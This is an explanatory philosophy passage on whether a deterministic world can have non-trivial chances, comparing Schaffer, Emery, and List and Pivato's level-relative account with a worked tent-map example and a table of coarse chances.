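Determinism threatens the contrast between past and future by making future chances zero or one too. Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that in a deterministic world only a function whose values are all zeros and ones can play the role of chance. That role includes connections with credence, possibility, time, laws and causation.

List and Pivato (2015) explain the connection with credence in *Emergent Chance*. Suppose the world is deterministic, and someone learns that the chance of heads tomorrow is 1/2. By the Principal Principle, her credence in heads should be 1/2 whatever other admissible evidence she has. But the complete history so far is admissible, and together with the laws it leaves only one possible future. Given that history, her credence must be one or zero, so the chance can't be 1/2.

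Those who accept this conclusion can still say that the past differs from the future, because we know more about the past and can influence only the future. When they call tomorrow's toss fifty-fifty, they are reporting a credence, as they would for a coin already tossed and hidden under someone's hand.

Others think a coin toss is chancy whether or not physics is deterministic. In *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, Emery argues that any reason for restricting non-trivial chances to indeterministic laws also supports a much stronger and less attractive restriction. She proposes that chances are the probabilities that explain frequencies. If a probability of 1/2 explains why about half of all coin tosses land heads, it is a chance, even if each toss had only one possible result.

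### Chance at a coarser level of description

List and Pivato agree with Schaffer about the most detailed description of a deterministic world, but argue that the same world can have non-trivial chances at a coarser level. They use a system whose state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the number doubles if it is at most 1/2. If it is above 1/2, one doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. Starting from 1/7, the states are

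1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7, 4/7, ...

Nothing in this system is random. We can describe it more coarsely by writing A for any number up to 1/2 and B for any number above it. The sequence becomes A, A, B, B, A, B and so on. Someone who uses only the letters can't tell from the first A what comes next, because starting numbers up to 1/4 lead to another A, and those between 1/4 and 1/2 lead to B. The two ranges are equally long, which suggests a chance of 1/2 for each letter. The same happens at every later step, so the letters behave like tosses of a fair coin.

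A statement is settled at this level if it is true in every possible sequence that begins with the actual letters so far, or false in every one. The chances for the sequence that begins A, A, B, B are as follows.

| Statement | After one letter | After two letters | After three letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second letter is A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| The third letter is B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The fourth letter is B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

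Every entry would be one from the start at the level of exact numbers, but each chance becomes zero or one at the level of letters when its letter appears, so that rule again distinguishes the past from the future.

A finer description still leaves chances between zero and one if it uses finitely many ranges. With four or eight equal ranges instead of two, the next state is still uncertain given all the earlier ones, because small differences in the starting number keep doubling. An error of one part in a billion grows to more than half the full range in 29 steps. List and Pivato say that chances other than 1/2 would also be consistent with the possible sequences, and that the equal ones are merely the most natural.

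List and Pivato apply the same idea to dice. At the level of ordinary description, two dice can have a 1/36 chance of both landing on one, even if the motion of every molecule is deterministic. Once the dice have landed behind a screen, the 1/36 is only a credence, as with the covered coin. By List and Pivato's test, a probability is purely a credence if it would become one or zero given the complete history at the level in question. The result of the hidden dice is therefore not chancy, but the result of the next throw is.

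Luke Glynn had already defended chances at different levels in 2010. According to List and Pivato, he and Loewer kept the detailed histories and calculated probabilities given only coarse information. On this approach, after the letters A and A, the starting number must be between 0 and 1/4, so the probability that it was at most 1/8 is 1/2. If this probability about the past is a chance, the zero-or-one rule fails for microscopic facts. List and Pivato avoid this result by giving coarse chances only to statements about letters, so the exact starting number has no coarse chance. They regard combining the two levels as a category mistake.

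Someone who agrees with Schaffer can use the same example against List and Pivato. If the first two letters are A, the third will be A if and only if the starting number was at most 1/8. The 1/2 chance of another A therefore seems to be a credence based on ignorance of a number fixed at the beginning, like that of someone guessing at a covered coin. List and Pivato can reply that the starting number isn't part of the history at the level of letters, and that no amount of information about earlier letters would reveal the next one. They accept that people may choose the coarser level only because their knowledge is limited, but they hold that the chances there are still objective, because what anyone knows doesn't affect which probabilities meet the conditions for chance at that level. They give up the idea, which Schaffer's argument assumes, that an event has a single chance apart from any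 level of description.
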